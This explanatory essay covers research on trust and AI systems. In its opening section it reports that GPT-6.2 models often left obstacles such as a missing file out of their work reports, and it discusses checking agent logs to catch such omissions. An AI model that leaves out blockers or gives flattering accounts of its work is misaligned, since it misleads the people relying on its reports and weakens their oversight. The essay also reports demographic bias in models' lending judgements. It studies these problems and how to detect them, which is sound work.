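When an AI system does a job on its own, its report can make the work look better than it was. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, the two new models did about as well as their predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

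OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the same models, has a section titled "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is something that stops work from going ahead. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce the omissions.

An omission like this can mislead a reader even if every sentence in the report is true. Suppose an agent has to compare this year's sales with last year's but can't find last year's file. If it presents this year's figures in a neat table and doesn't mention the missing file, the reader may assume that it made the comparison and found nothing worth noting. Mirsky and colleagues make the general point that selectively disclosing true facts can change someone's decisions.

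In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made participants more confident but didn't help them find mistakes. A polished work report could have the same effect, but the experiment didn't test such reports. OpenAI measured how often the models left things out, but not how often people were misled.

### AI systems as judges of trustworthiness

AI systems also have to judge others. A bank may ask a language model how much to lend an applicant, and an agent in a team must decide whether to rely on another agent's answer.

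*A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) compared five models from OpenAI and Google with human participants. The models and participants read descriptions of people and made five kinds of decisions about them: how to rate a manager, how much to lend a business owner, how much to donate to someone starting a charity, how many days to spend on a guided trip, and how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. The researchers varied how competent, benevolent and honest the person seemed, as well as the person's age, gender and religion, and ran 43,200 simulations.

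The models responded to the descriptions much more strongly than people did. When the researchers changed a manager from low to high on one quality, the ratings rose by the following amounts on average:

| Quality described | Models (rating points) | People (rating points) |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.58 | 1.57 |
| Benevolence | 3.29 | 1.49 |
| Integrity | 3.22 | 1.28 |

People tended to merge the three qualities into a general impression of a good or bad person, much as trustworthiness ratings of faces follow general goodness. The models kept the qualities more separate. Across the five situations, the models gave benevolence more weight than people did, while people relied mainly on competence and integrity. Lerman and Dover suggest that people are warier of "nice" signals when serious money or responsibility is at stake.

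When deciding on loans and donations, some models counted benevolence strongly in a person's favor, while others gave it little weight or counted it against the person after accounting for competence and integrity. Some also favored older and male loan applicants, and these demographic effects were stronger and more systematic than those among the human participants.

The models' decisions were more consistent than people's, but the study couldn't test whether they were accurate, because the people in the descriptions were invented and there is no record of whether they repaid a loan or looked after the children. The number of simulations can also mislead. The study had only five models, and running one model thousands of times is more like asking one person the same question thousands of times than like recruiting thousands of people.

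The result might worry a lender who uses such a model, because applicants could gain more by presenting themselves as kind to the model than to a human loan officer. But the experimenters, not the applicants, wrote the descriptions, and a model might discount the same words if they came from someone who wanted the money.

Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Do You Trust Me?*, looked for signs of trustworthiness judgments inside three small language models. They fed each model 1,400 personal accounts of purchases that readers had rated for trustworthiness. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activity of each attention head, one of the many small components that combine information from different parts of a text. Each probe predicted whether readers had found an account trustworthy. The best probe for each model was right 62 to 67 percent of the time.

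Those figures are inflated, because they are the best results from around a thousand attention heads in each model. The researchers tested each probe on 280 accounts, a fifth of the total. If half of those accounts counted as trustworthy, the best of a thousand probes that guessed at random could reach about 60 percent. The models therefore seem to pick up something, but probably not much. The probes predicted only readers' impressions, and nobody checked whether the accounts were true.

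### How agents treat a partner with a record

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents learn from a partner's behavior. Asking an agent how much it trusts another would only produce more text, so Chen measured how often the agent paid to check its partner's work, and treated fewer checks as more trust.

Four agents play an escape game in which one of them must volunteer the correct four-part password. Each agent knows the answer to only one part. For the other parts, it can see which teammates have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one coin to see a puzzle and solve it independently, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees everyone still in the game, but a wrong one eliminates the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random.

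Three of the agents ran on the model being tested. The fourth, D, followed a script, which let Chen decide when it would be wrong. Some models check a lot and others very little whatever their partners do, so Chen compared agents that could remember earlier games with agents on the same model that started each game with no memory.

Four of the six models checked far less when they could remember that D had always been right:

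| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, D always right | Checks per game, D wrong once at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

Checks fell by roughly 60 to 85 percent for the four larger models and by little or nothing for the two smaller ones. These totals include checks on the whole team, including teammates that ran on the same model. Chen also reports the share of checks aimed at D, which gives a rough estimate of the number of checks on D. For Claude Opus 4.6, this estimate fell from about 1.2 per game to about 0.2, so the model was relying more on D in particular as well as checking less overall.

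After an early mistake by D, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed a much larger share of their checks at D. The two Claude models spread their checks over the whole team, including agents that had made no mistakes. When D was right for three games and then wrong twice, checking rose again.

The timing of mistakes mattered more than their number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57 percent of its checks at D after two mistakes in a row, but only 24 percent after two mistakes far apart. That was about the same as after a single mistake, even though the later of the two mistakes was more recent. Chen proposes that the agents carry a compressed story from game to game, and that two failures in a row make a clearer story than two scattered ones. If so, an agent's memory of a partner's record is also a kind of impression, and it can leave out information that is in the full record.

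Constant checking did not keep agents safe. The agent that never learned to rely on its partners had the worst score in every scenario where D made mistakes, and 99 percent of its eliminations came from the penalty for indecision. This result depends on the game's penalty for waiting. Heavy checking could be the better policy in a job where a missed error does serious harm and a delay does little. The samples were also small, with five runs per model for the always-reliable partner and ten for each pattern of mistakes.

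Chen's agents had no description of D to weigh against its behavior, so the experiment can't show what they would do if D had an agent card describing it as highly reliable. A direct test would vary the card and the record separately, as Rezlescu and colleagues did with faces and records of past returns. Agents might give the card a little weight, as people did with the face in that study. Or they might rely on it much more, because they receive both the card and the summary of past games as text, and Lerman and Dover found that models respond strongly to descriptions.

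### Where the comparison with faces holds

A model's manner affects people much as a face does. It raises or lowers trust without a matching change in reliability, as the longer explanations did. Different people also seem to read it in similar ways, and many act on it.

Training tends to give AI systems a manner that wins trust. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers. If people rate confident and friendly answers highly, training will produce more of them, whether or not the answers are right. Ibrahim and colleagues' preprint cites earlier work that found training models to match human preferences can make them more helpful but less factually accurate.

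A company chooses how its chatbot sounds, whereas someone with an honest-looking face has usually done nothing to get it. If a chatbot's manner is misleading, someone can therefore be held responsible for it, as with a salesman's patter.

### Where the comparison fails

The most important difference is that researchers can measure signs of a language model's reliability on a question. Neutral photographs seem to contain little information about a person's honesty, but the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested had internal probabilities that separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. The models' ordinary explanations conveyed little of this to readers. Unlike a person's face, a model's answers could be made to reflect its reliability, because developers could train it to say "I am not sure" when its probabilities are low.

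Whether AI systems are made to word their answers cautiously depends on companies' incentives. Cautious wording lowers people's confidence in an answer, so a company that trains its system for user approval may get lower ratings by adding it, even if users end up better informed. Mirsky and colleagues argue that designers should aim for appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance, and should base statements of confidence on evidence from the task and demonstrated performance.

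How a model sounds and how it behaves are also harder to separate than they are in a person. Changing a trustee's photograph in a trust game doesn't change how much the trustee returns, but when Ibrahim and colleagues changed how a model sounded, its answers changed too, because the same network produces both. A developer who adjusts only a model's tone therefore has to retest its accuracy.

Track records are much better for AI systems than for babysitters. A parent can ask perhaps two previous employers about a babysitter, and their answers apply only to her. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so testing one copy is informative about all of them. If a model gets 90 percent of 500 test questions right, the margin of error is about 3 points either way.

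A shared record applies only to one version of the model, in conditions like those of the test. Most warm models, for example, scored well on standard tests despite making extra errors elsewhere. Copies of a model share its weaknesses, so asking a second copy to confirm an answer gives much weaker evidence than asking a second person who knows the subject.

Users may also not know whether the system in front of them is the one with the good record. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that organizations sometimes claim to run one program when they are suspected of running another. They describe trusted computing, a set of techniques, including special hardware and cryptographic proofs, that can certify that a particular program generated a particular output from a particular input. If agent cards came with such certificates, another agent could confirm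 which program it was dealing with, but it would still need test results to judge how well the program did the task.

Finally, an AI system can leave a log, a step-by-step record of its work, which a reader can compare with its report. In the missing sales file example, the log would show that the agent looked for last year's figures and did not find them. Reading every log would take too long, but a sample is often enough. If an agent leaves an obstacle out of one report in 20, someone who checks 20 reports at random has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one omission, and someone who checks 60 has a 95 percent chance. The findings also apply to other copies of the same model doing the same kind of work.
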